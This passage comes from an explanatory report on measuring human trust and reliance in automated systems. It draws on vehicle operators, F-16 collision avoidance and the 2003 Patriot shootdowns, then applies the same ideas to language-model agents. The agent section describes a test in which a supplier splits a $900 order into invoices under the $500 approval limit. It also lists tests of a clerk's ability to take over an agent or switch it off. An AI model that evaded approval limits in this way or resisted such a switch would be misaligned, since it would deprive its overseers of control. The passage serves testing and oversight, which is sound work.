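The wrong-acceptance rate is 28/40 = 70%, and the wrong-rejection rate is 8/160 = 5%. If the operator corrects every error they reject, but every correct path they reject is lost, the team gets 152 + 12 = 164 of the 200 decisions right. That is 82%, compared with 80% for the vehicle alone.

This operator might well give the vehicle a high score on a trust questionnaire, but neither that score nor the overall acceptance rate of 90% would reveal the 28 bad paths. A second operator who accepted all 160 right paths and 20 wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate, but the team would get 90% of decisions right.

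The 82% also depends on what happens after a rejection. If the operator corrects only half of the rejected errors, the team gets 79% right, which is worse than the vehicle alone. If the operator replaces every rejected path with a good one, including the eight that were already good, the team gets 86% right. The testers should therefore keep the simulation running after each decision to see the outcome.

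In general, if the vehicle is right with probability *p*, and the operator's wrong-acceptance and wrong-rejection rates are *a* and *r*, then under the original assumptions:

team accuracy = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

With this operator's rates, the team is right more often than the vehicle alone only if the vehicle is right less than about 86% of the time. If an update raised the vehicle's accuracy to 95% and the operator's rates stayed the same, the team would be right only 92% of the time, because the operator would reject more good paths than bad ones.

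Training operators to be more suspicious does not necessarily help. *Signal detection theory* treats a person's ability to tell whether the vehicle is right as separate from their general willingness to accept what it does. If training changes only the willingness, and lowers wrong acceptance from 70% to 30%, the standard model predicts that wrong rejection will rise from 5% to about 28%. If the vehicle is right 80% of the time, the team's accuracy would fall to 72%.

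The army might still prefer this result, because the operator would approve 12 bad paths instead of 28. Approving a bad path could injure a worker, whereas rejecting a good one might waste only a few minutes. Accuracy weights both errors equally, so the army should set a separate limit for each.

### What questionnaires measure

In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire. It has 12 statements about a system, five negative and seven positive, which people rate from 1 to 7. The first is "The system is deceptive".

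The scale was less carefully tested than its popularity suggests. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) note that Jian and colleagues tested single words, did not report how they turned them into statements, and may never have tested the statements. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that at least 100 reports had used the original scale unaltered, and that it skews answers towards positive ratings. This bias would matter most if the army required an average score above a fixed number such as 5. It would matter less when comparing two screen designs, since it might raise both scores by a similar amount.

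The scale may also measure more than one thing. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted separate scales for trust and distrust much better than a single scale running from distrust to trust, which did not fit.

Averaging ratings of trust and distrust can mislead. Suppose an operator rates every positive statement 6 and every negative one 7. After the tester reverses the negative ratings, the average is 3.9, almost the same as for an operator who answers 4 throughout. The first operator has strong and conflicting feelings about the vehicle, perhaps because it drives well by day and badly at night, while the second may have no opinion. Scharowski and colleagues argue for measuring trust and distrust separately, since distrust of an untrustworthy system is justified.

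The Institute for Defense Analyses developed a shorter questionnaire for defence testing, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Four of its nine statements concern how well the person understands the system, and five concern how well it performs. Comparing the two helps with diagnosis, because an operator who rates the system's performance highly but their own understanding poorly may need training about the vehicle's limits.

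In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) tested whether TOAST scores match behaviour. They recruited 294 people online to sort pictures of bullets and empty casings with help from an automated system. The system was 90% accurate for half of the participants and 60% accurate for the rest. Participants first chose whether to use it for each picture, then for groups of four, with varying penalties for mistakes.

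On average, participants settled into a steady level of reliance after about 15 decisions. Porter and Fealing expected that level to correlate with the TOAST scores at the end, but it did not. The participants were paid a dollar or two to sort pictures, so the result may not hold for soldiers with more experience and more at stake. Still, it is a good reason not to substitute TOAST for observing reliance.

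A questionnaire about a specific task might predict behaviour better. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025; not the Lee of Lee and See) presents a measure called responsivity, with questions written for the machine and task being tested. In a pilot, people gave higher scores to the system designed to be more responsive. But some participants appeared to have copied and pasted their answers, and the work on how the scores relate to behaviour was still under way.

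### Behaviour and bodily signals

Behavioural measures record what the operator does, such as accepting a proposed path, taking control or opening the raw video before deciding. To count how often operators accept a wrong proposal, testers must know which proposals were wrong, which is easier in a simulator than on a real road. Testers also cannot infer the operator's motive from the action. Porter and Fealing point out that somebody may rely on a machine out of boredom or because the task is too strenuous to do alone.

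Physiological measures include heart rate, sweating, brain activity and eye movements. They can be recorded continuously without interrupting the operator's work, but changes in them rarely have a single possible explanation. An operator's heart rate may rise because of distrust, a difficult junction or a cup of coffee. Razin and Alexander describe measuring trust from physiology as an active research area.

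| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | Whether people report more trust or distrust in one design than another | Whether they accept the right actions |
| TOAST | Whether reported trust comes with reported understanding | Whether that understanding is correct |
| Accepting, rejecting and taking control | Over-reliance and under-reliance, if testers know the right answers | Whether trust, workload or boredom caused them |
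| Eye movements | Whether the operator looked at the cones before accepting | Whether the operator noticed a missing cone |
| Heart rate, sweating and brain activity | Changes in stress or effort during a run | Which cause produced the change |

Razin and Alexander recommend combining measures. For example, if an operator reports little trust but accepts every path without checking it, high workload is a likely explanation. Adding a third operator for every eight vehicles may then help more than further training on the vehicle's limits.

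### Too few failures to measure

Testers have few chances to observe over-reliance when a system is reliable. If the supply vehicle proposes a wrong path 1% of the time, 200 proposals will contain about two wrong ones on average, and there is a 13% chance that they contain none. If there are two and the operator rejects both, the rate at which the operator accepts wrong paths could still be as high as about 78%, at 95% confidence.

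To get 40 wrong paths without interfering, the team would need about 4,000 proposals. At 20 proposals an hour, that takes 200 hours.

The team could instead plant 40 wrong paths among 200, but operators would soon learn that one path in five is bad. The test would then measure their reliance on an 80% accurate vehicle, not the 99% accurate one the army is buying. The test would probably underestimate over-reliance. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

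Each remedy has a cost:

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one failure late in each operator's session | The operator has not learned to expect failures | One result per person. Forty sessions of five hours still take 200 hours. |
| Test at failure rates of 20%, 10% and 5%, then estimate the result at 1% | Many more failures per hour | The estimate depends on the curve the team chooses |
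| Leave long normal periods between planted failures | Trust may return to its usual level | More hours, and operators may still remember the earlier failure |
| Record how often operators check the video before accepting | Every proposal provides data | An operator can look at the video without noticing the fault |
| Insert simulated failures into everyday work | Realistic workload and fatigue | An operator may dismiss a real failure as another test |

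Airports use the last remedy for luggage screening. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag, then display a notice that it was a test. A fake failure must never be able to move the supply vehicle's real wheels, so using a simulator during the operator's normal shift may be safer.

Research on driving offers some support for spacing failures out. In driving-simulator experiments, Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, found that malfunctions lowered trust only temporarily. However, a driver whose trust has recovered may still watch the road more than before the malfunction. Lee and See report that early unreliability lowers trust and reliance even after the machine improves, so a planted failure in the first ten minutes could affect the rest of the session.

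The operator's other work has to be realistic too. In the experiments that Lee and See describe, people detected almost all failures when monitoring was their only task, but did much worse when they had other tasks. This remained true with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. In another experiment, ten minutes of manual control substantially improved people's later detection of failures. Letting operators warm up by driving manually may therefore make them look more vigilant than they would be on an ordinary shift.

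### The number of operators

Suppose 10 operators each face 20 planted failures. The team has 200 results, but results from the same person tend to be alike, because some people check every path and others hardly check any. The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity, from 0 if results from one person are no more alike than results from different people, to 1 if each person always responds in the same way. With *m* results per person and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent results is roughly:

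total results / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 200 results carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. A hundred operators facing two failures each would also produce 200 results, but these would be equivalent to about 154 independent ones. More trials with the original ten operators could never raise the equivalent number above 10/0.3, or about 33.

People can differ greatly in how many automation failures they detect. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment that grouped people by their scores on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. Under one condition, high scorers detected 53.4% of failures and low scorers detected 18.7%. The researchers were surprised that the high scorers did better, so a test team should not use such a questionnaire to predict who will be vigilant.

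The sample also limits what the army can claim about operators it has not tested. If ten randomly chosen operators all stay within the limit on wrong acceptance, the army can be 95% confident only that no more than 26% of its operators would exceed it. If the ten are volunteers from the vehicle's development team, the army may learn little about newly trained soldiers.

### Trust measurements with soldiers

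The Pentagon established a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a US Army laboratory's work for it with 114 soldiers at six events:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with robots expected by 2030 and 2040 |
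| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live drops and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained and fought mock battles over three weeks, by day and night |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 used drones to drop training rounds, and six trained with the armed robot |

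The researchers used questionnaires, group discussions, body cameras and audio recorders. They also reproduced errors from the live exercises in the virtual environment, which is a sensible way to make planted failures realistic.

The researchers wrote their own questionnaire because existing ones did not cover battlefield concerns such as hitting friendly troops. They asked soldiers to compare the AI with a human "battle buddy". In a statistical analysis of the answers, they found four factors, one of which made little sense, and concluded that this version may not clearly measure trust. They attributed this partly to questions that were confusing or asked about two things at once.

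Equipment failures also disrupted the live-fire event. The researchers had assigned soldiers to groups whose drones would succeed at different rates, but the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The programme shows that testers can collect detailed data from soldiers in realistic conditions. However, readers cannot tell from its overview whether the soldiers' trust was calibrated, because it does not report how often they relied on the machines correctly.

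### Experiments on human-AI teams

Civilian experiments provide more evidence about joint performance. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 of them in a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone, but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

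When humans alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on the humans' results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was stronger, adding humans made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. This fits the calculation for the supply vehicle, in which the same operator improves on the accuracy of an 80% accurate vehicle but reduces that of a 95% accurate one. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising for creating content such as text.

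The experiments covered many kinds of task, but few resembled supervising four vehicles for a whole shift, so testers cannot use the average to predict how much the operator will help or harm. The average does show that they need to compare the team with the machine alone as well as with the human alone, because almost any good machine can make the team outperform the human alone, even if the operator adds nothing.

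Later experiments, reported by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in 2025, suggest some reasons for poor reliance. People overestimated the accuracy of answers from large language models, and longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. People became better at judging which answers were right when the wording reflected the model's confidence. For the supply vehicle, "lane probably clear, one cone unclear" may therefore lead to better decisions than a long and confident description of the lane.

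People can also misjudge the team's performance. In a 2026 paper by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, 246 people used an AI system to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Operators who are asked how well they and the vehicle performed together could make a similar mistake, so testers should score the decisions directly.

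### Trust readiness levels

NASA and many other agencies rate the maturity of a technology on a scale from 1 to 9. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, propose a similar scale for trust in autonomous space systems, alongside one for the technology. At each level, somebody has to find the system's performance acceptable, and from level 2 also understandable:

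| Level | Who judges it | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A designer | The concept, then the performance of the task |
| 3–4 | A tester | One task condition, then several, including some that could cause errors |
| 5–7 | An operator | A simulation, then a relevant environment, then real operations |
| 8 | An operator | Several conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators | The same range of conditions |

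Plotting trust against technical readiness shows where the two don't match, which matters because a higher trust level is not good in itself. Operators of a supply vehicle at trust level 7 but technical level 4 would probably be overconfident. If the levels were reversed, they would probably be underusing a capable machine.

The scale has two weaknesses as a set of requirements. "Acceptable" and "understandable" have no numerical limits, so an appealing but misleading display might help a system reach a higher level. The scale also doesn't require operators to see the system under conditions known to cause errors until level 8, after they have accepted it in real operations. An army adapting the scale should deliberately introduce failures in the level 5 simulation, where nobody can be hurt.

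Hobbs and colleagues also describe a way to build trust gradually. At first, the system decides what it would do but does not act, so operators can check its decisions. NASA did this with AEGIS, software that chooses scientific targets for its Mars rovers, before letting it carry out the whole activity. Testers of the supply vehicle could do the same and record the operator's choice before revealing the vehicle's. They could then see whether the operator abandons good decisions to follow bad advice.

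### Different stakeholders, different tests

The trust of people other than the operator also affects safety. Razin and Alexander argue for separate tests for users, testers, regulators and the public because each group needs different evidence. For example, an operator needs to know what the vehicle can do and when, but a developmental tester may need to inspect the algorithm.

For the supply vehicle, a test might cover these decisions:

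- The operator decides whether to accept a proposed path. Testers count wrong acceptances and rejections.
- The commander decides how many vehicles to assign to each operator. Testers present summaries of good and bad test results and see whether the commander changes the number.
- The road worker decides whether to step in front of an approaching vehicle. Testers use a simulation to see whether workers expect it to stop from distances at which it cannot.
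- The regulator decides whether to permit the vehicle on public roads. Testers check whether the regulator can find the untested conditions in the evidence.

Averaging trust across operators, commanders and the people who work near the vehicle would hide problems within each group. If an overconfident commander gives each operator eight vehicles, the operators cannot make up for it, even if their own trust is well calibrated. Workers may also have started to walk in front of the vehicle because it has always stopped so far, and a test with operators would not reveal this.

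### Whether testers should measure trust at all

One could argue that testers should ignore trust and measure only how well the human and machine perform together. The army wants supplies to arrive without injuries, whatever the operators feel about the vehicle. Trust questionnaires differ in what they measure, and in Porter and Fealing's experiment the scores did not correlate with reliance.

*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report for the US Air Force, prefers the term *justified confidence*, a judgement based on evidence, to a simple yes or no about trust. It adopts a definition by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, in which a trustworthy system dependably does what it should, dependably avoids doing what it should not, and will dependably be used correctly by the people it is meant to work with. The last condition lets testers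 count over-reliance as a fault of the system without asking anyone about their attitudes.

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes scoring trustworthiness from checklists about development. The items include whether end users helped write the detailed requirements and whether the developers defined the hardware's limits. If the limits are defined, testers test up to them, and if not, they test the hardware until it fails. Such checklists can help to plan tests early, but a programme could satisfy every item and still produce a screen that leads operators to accept 70% of wrong paths.

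Razin and Alexander defend measuring trust because misplaced trust can have serious consequences. Joint performance can also reveal a problem late and without showing its cause. If a vehicle fails 1% of the time, a team could perform well for months before anyone discovers that the operator never checks anything. When the vehicle does fail, the outcome does not show whether the operator trusted it too much, misunderstood the screen or was busy elsewhere, and each cause needs a different remedy.

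People may also behave differently after the test. Testers can tell an operator to keep the system on, but in service a pilot who distrusts a collision-avoidance system may switch it off. Similarly, a user tired of a software agent's requests may approve them all. Asking about trust can give early warning of such changes, even if it cannot predict exactly what a person will do.

It is better to base the pass criteria on behaviour and joint performance, and to use questionnaires to find out why a team failed. Trust scores should not override evidence that operators make good decisions or approve dangerous paths. If the army paid its supplier for high trust scores, the supplier could earn the money by making the screen more attractive. Paying instead for fewer wrong acceptances, without more wrong rejections, would require the supplier to help operators tell good paths from bad ones.

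## Two fielded systems: F-16 collision avoidance and the Patriot missile battery

The supply vehicle is invented, but two real American military systems show how requirements, tests and operator behaviour affect one another. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In 2003, Patriot units in the Iraq war shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

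### Ranked requirements for the F-16

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. Such accidents account for 75% of F-16 deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Older systems only gave warnings, which cannot help an unconscious pilot and which conscious pilots often ignored. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the technology. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Swihart and colleagues, 2011) concluded that accidents would not fall substantially further without a system that flies the aircraft out of danger itself.

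Skoog, in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a 2009 briefing by the project's manager at NASA, lists three design criteria in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system may act only when it is reasonably certain that it will not make the situation worse.
2. **Do not impede the pilot.** It must not interrupt normal missions with unwanted recoveries.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions comes last in the ranking because pilots can switch the system off, and it then protects nobody. Designers can also use the ranking to decide what to do when two requirements conflict. For example, they would have to leave one more type of crash unprevented if preventing it meant that the system pulled up during ordinary low flying. Skoog presents the ranking as the findings of 22 years of work on an experimental F-16, with more than 40 evaluation pilots and over 2,500 automatic recoveries.

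The only decision delegated to the software is when to start a recovery. It does not choose where to fly or whether to continue the mission. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at five times the force of gravity, and a climb. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain ahead. If waiting longer would bring the aircraft too close to the ground, the software starts the recovery.

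### Turning "do not impede" into a number

The requirement "do not impede the pilot" is as vague as "avoid people" until somebody defines an unwanted recovery. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers defined one. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

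The developers used the term *nuisance budget* for the time between that moment and the last moment at which the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground will normally have pulled up before this period begins, so a recovery during it is unlikely to interrupt an intended maneuver.

Earlier efforts had measured the margin as height above the ground, but the time a given height gives the pilot depends on the dive angle. At 200 m/s, an aircraft loses 100 m of height per second in a 30-degree dive but only about 35 m in a 10-degree dive. A 150 m margin would therefore last 1.5 s in the steeper dive and more than 4 s in the shallower one. In the shallower dive, a recovery would be more likely to begin before the pilot had meant to pull up.

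The army could set a limit on the supply vehicle's braking monitor in the same way. At 10 m/s, the monitor has to act when a person is 17 m ahead. Suppose experienced drivers approach a dummy and brake as late as they comfortably can, and the last to brake does so 20 m away. The monitor then has a budget of 3 m, or 0.3 s, in which it can act without braking before any of them would have. If some drivers waited until 15 m, there would be no budget, and the army would have to accept some unwanted braking or reduce the 5 m gap.

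### Flight tests for both kinds of error

The flight tests had to show that the system recovers the aircraft when it should and stays inactive otherwise. Skoog's plan included staged collision runs and separate blocks of flights to look for unwanted recoveries. Some of these flights followed set manoeuvres and others were flown more freely. The collision runs covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, upright and inverted flight, and different terrain and external loads. The team also measured how much the navigation system, the terrain map and the autopilot each contributed to the total error.

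To aim an aircraft at a mountain safely, the team used *available reaction time*, which is how long a recovery could be delayed before it was too late. The team planned to simulate every run first, then begin flying with at least 4 s available and reduce this to 3, 2 and 1.5 s on selected runs. The sequence would stop earlier if the crew reached their comfort threshold. Staff in a control room monitored the aircraft's altitude, speed and angle and could order the pilot to abort.

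The programme flew more than 141 hours and made over 1,600 automatic recoveries in total, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. On the last flight, an engineer on board saw the aircraft kick up dirt from the desert floor without an unwanted recovery. This is a demanding test of the second requirement, but it doesn't show how often unwanted recoveries occur. Even 141 hours without an unwanted recovery would rule out only rates above about one per 47 hours, at 95% confidence.

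Engineers continued to adjust the system after 2010. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes to the predicted paths, recoveries, altitude buffers and pilot interface, intended to widen protection and reduce unwanted activations. According to the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, the test team at first let pilots override the system at any time, but extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed the team's view.

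Careful development also took time, and by 2009 Skoog had counted five deaths and seven accidents since the start of the project that the system could have prevented.

The Air Force began installing the full system in F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, though this count is undated and may now be too low. One of the pilots was unconscious, and a cockpit video shows the recovery. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes it as the fourth confirmed save. The laboratory states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design goal based on past accidents, so it is not a success rate measured in service.

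### What pilots trusted and why

Lyons and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots answered an online survey about their attitudes and experiences, then gave interviews of 20 to 60 minutes, which the researchers searched for common themes. Four influences on trust stood out:

- The system avoided false alarms, which was the most important influence.
- The pilots had seen it work reliably in tests.
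- Two arrowheads on the head-up display moved together as a recovery approached, so pilots could anticipate it.
- The recovery resembled the one that pilots learn in training.

The arrowheads could also encourage too much reliance. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot might use them to fly closer to the ground than before, although the designers assumed that pilots would not change how they flew. A tester can check this by comparing how low the same pilots fly with and without the arrowheads.

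The study explains why these pilots came to accept the system, but it does not show whether their trust was calibrated, because it did not compare their expectations with the system's performance in different conditions. Skoog, who co-wrote the study, had also managed the project that built the system.

Test pilots know far more about a new system than most of its eventual users, so the Air Force started a four-year study of operational pilots, described in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Nhut Ho and colleagues published the first year's results in 2017, based on interviews with F-16 pilots. The pilots generally trusted the system but remained somewhat sceptical. Reliable performance and news of lives saved strengthened their trust, and they tended to blame faults on hardware. The interviews also supported the earlier concern that the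 arrowheads might change how pilots fly. A separate online survey of 142 operational pilots found that trust depended on the pilot, the situation and what the pilot had learned about the system.

### Patriot's automatic mode

In *semi-automatic* mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in *automatic* mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The F-16 system's developers spent years limiting when it could act, but Patriot's developers took the logic for its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft are common and objects are harder to identify. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, gives this history in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

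When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to control each step of an interception. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the army came to trust it. According to Hawley, the mode was almost all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence a decision.

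### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several causes that combined:

- The software's criteria covered many missiles from around the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
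- The Tornado did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The difference matters for a test because an operator might have time to query a classification and contact headquarters in a minute, but probably not in 10 seconds.

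According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. An operator can therefore follow procedures and still make a disastrous decision.

### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track appeared, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused a launch. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its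 seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

A press report in the AI Incident Database describes the first error differently. It cites a US Central Command summary, in which a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and the headquarters then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. In both versions, the people involved believed they were dealing with a missile.

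The standby procedure had given an ordinary command a second meaning:

| Mode | Effect of returning a launcher to ready during an attack |
|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | The system waits for an operator to authorise firing |
| Automatic | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

A test with two rows would have exposed the danger if testers had asked the director, before each order, what that order would do. But commanders had introduced the procedure during a war, in the eleven days between the shootdowns. An army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the army trained them to do.

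### What testers already knew

Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Hawley found that developers had not fully corrected the causes, and that information about them had not reached operator training or battle procedures. The army assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, but no test checked whether they could. Testers had relied heavily on questionnaires and assessments of controls and displays, even as added automation changed the operator's job from controlling the system to supervising it.

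The electronic identification system was also a known weakness. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance, reported that this system had worked poorly in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough to get it properly fixed.

Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Operators have little reason to look for mistakes if they have never seen the system make one. The army's inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. The army had also reduced the crews' experience and training after 1991.

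Such mistakes were more likely to matter because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with nine true ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false.

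Patriot's actual error rate also depends heavily on what a tester counts. Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The second figure measures how often a decision to fire was wrong, and a requirement based only on flights could miss it and make the system look safe. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in 10,000 is misclassified, testers would need almost 30,000 flights without an error. In 2005, DOT&E therefore called for simulations connected to real Patriot equipment, with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

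### What changed after 2003

The immediate response after the second shootdown was to require Patriot crews to get specific permission from the Air Force before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this is often impractical against ballistic missiles because there is too little time to ask.

The Defense Science Board recommended better identification equipment, a better shared picture of the airspace, and more operator control over important actions. The U.S. Army (2004) reported changes to hardware, software and procedures. Instructors also began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question the system's classifications. The Army tried adding a coordination centre at battalion headquarters so that engagement decisions would no longer depend on two people in a van.

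A 2006 test of new software still produced too many simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and too many conditions that could cause them. The crews had not reached the required standard in training, so it was hard to tell whether poor results came from the software or the crews. Testers rewrote events to work around the crews' weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office calls this kind of test a *hollow test* because it fulfils the obligation to test but adds little knowledge about the system.

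The army's evaluators had the authority to require a plan for fixing faulty equipment, but not for fixing faulty training. A request to release the new software mostly omitted the human problems. Such failures are not unique to Patriot. *Machine Failing* (2024) links several accidents, including the 2003 shootdowns, to flaws in buying and developing military software. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

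### The two systems compared

| | F-16 collision avoidance | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated decision | When to begin one type of recovery | What an object is and, in automatic mode, whether to fire at it |
| Requirement protecting the operator's role | "Do not impede", with a measured time limit | "Positive human control", which Hawley says nobody clearly defined |
| Tests of the failures that mattered | Staged collisions and attempts to provoke unwanted recoveries | Misclassification appeared in tests, but nobody tested whether operators could correct it |
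| What operators learned about the limits | Test pilots experienced recoveries and helped to set the activation time | Training omitted known faults and encouraged unquestioning trust |

The two programmes differed most clearly in how they used evidence about people. The F-16 developers measured when pilots would act and designed the software around the results, whereas the army assumed what Patriot operators would do and did not test the assumption. This criticism of the army holds regardless of how the war turned out, because the evidence was missing before either shootdown.

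It is harder to establish how much the difference in testing explains the results, because the two systems also had different tasks. The F-16 has to avoid fixed terrain, and it carries a map of that terrain. Patriot has to infer what a fast-moving object is from radar data and from another aircraft's identification equipment, which may have failed. Holding fire until the last moment might have saved the Tornado, but the same delay against a real missile could kill the people Patriot was protecting. Patriot also did its main job well, as the board judged eight of its nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

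The evidence about operators is not comparable either. Researchers interviewed F-16 pilots about a system that was working, while investigators examined Patriot crews after people had died. Hawley had warned the army about the automatic mode in 1992, which makes his account unusually well informed but also gives him a stake in the explanation. Two well-known cases, one a success and the other a failure, are also no basis for estimating how many systems succeeded after poor tests or failed after good ones.

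The army could test the effect of training more directly. It could randomly assign Patriot crews to the usual drills or to practice with known misclassifications, give both groups the same simulated attacks, and count the friendly aircraft each group shoots down and the missiles it lets through.

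## Applying the steps to agents built on language models

The F-16's collision avoidance software decides only when to pull up, while an agent built on a language model may have to decide almost anything. A *language model* is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. An *agent* connects the model to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. The model writes a command, other software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

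Suppose the depot that runs the supply vehicles gives its clerk an agent that orders spare parts. The agent reads the depot's email, compares suppliers' websites and places orders. Its requirements are a written policy, with rules such as "ask the clerk before spending more than $500". Its operational design domain includes any email anybody might send to the depot, so a tester cannot reduce the conditions to six factors with a few values each. Its operator is the clerk, who has no training in supervising software and has other work to do.

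A tester can still derive test cases from the policy. To test the $500 limit, the tester can use orders of $499, $500 and $501. In a harder case, a supplier offers to split a $900 order into two invoices of $450. If the agent accepts without asking, the tester cannot score the run, because the policy does not specify whether the limit applies to each invoice or to the whole purchase.

### Levels based on the user's role

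The level schemes for vehicles and weapons fit such an agent poorly. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by what the user does. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to work without its user's involvement. Each of their five roles gives the tester something different to check:

| Level and user's role | What the user does | A test for the ordering agent |
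|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | A part runs low, and the agent orders nothing until the clerk asks |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The clerk takes over halfway through an order, and nobody orders the part twice |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but cannot take over directly | The clerk changes the delivery date, and the agent corrects every order that depends on it |
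| 4. Approver | Resolves blockages and approves consequential actions | The agent proposes the wrong part, and the clerk has to notice |
| 5. Observer | Watches a log and can only switch the agent off | The clerk uses the switch during an order, and no payment follows |

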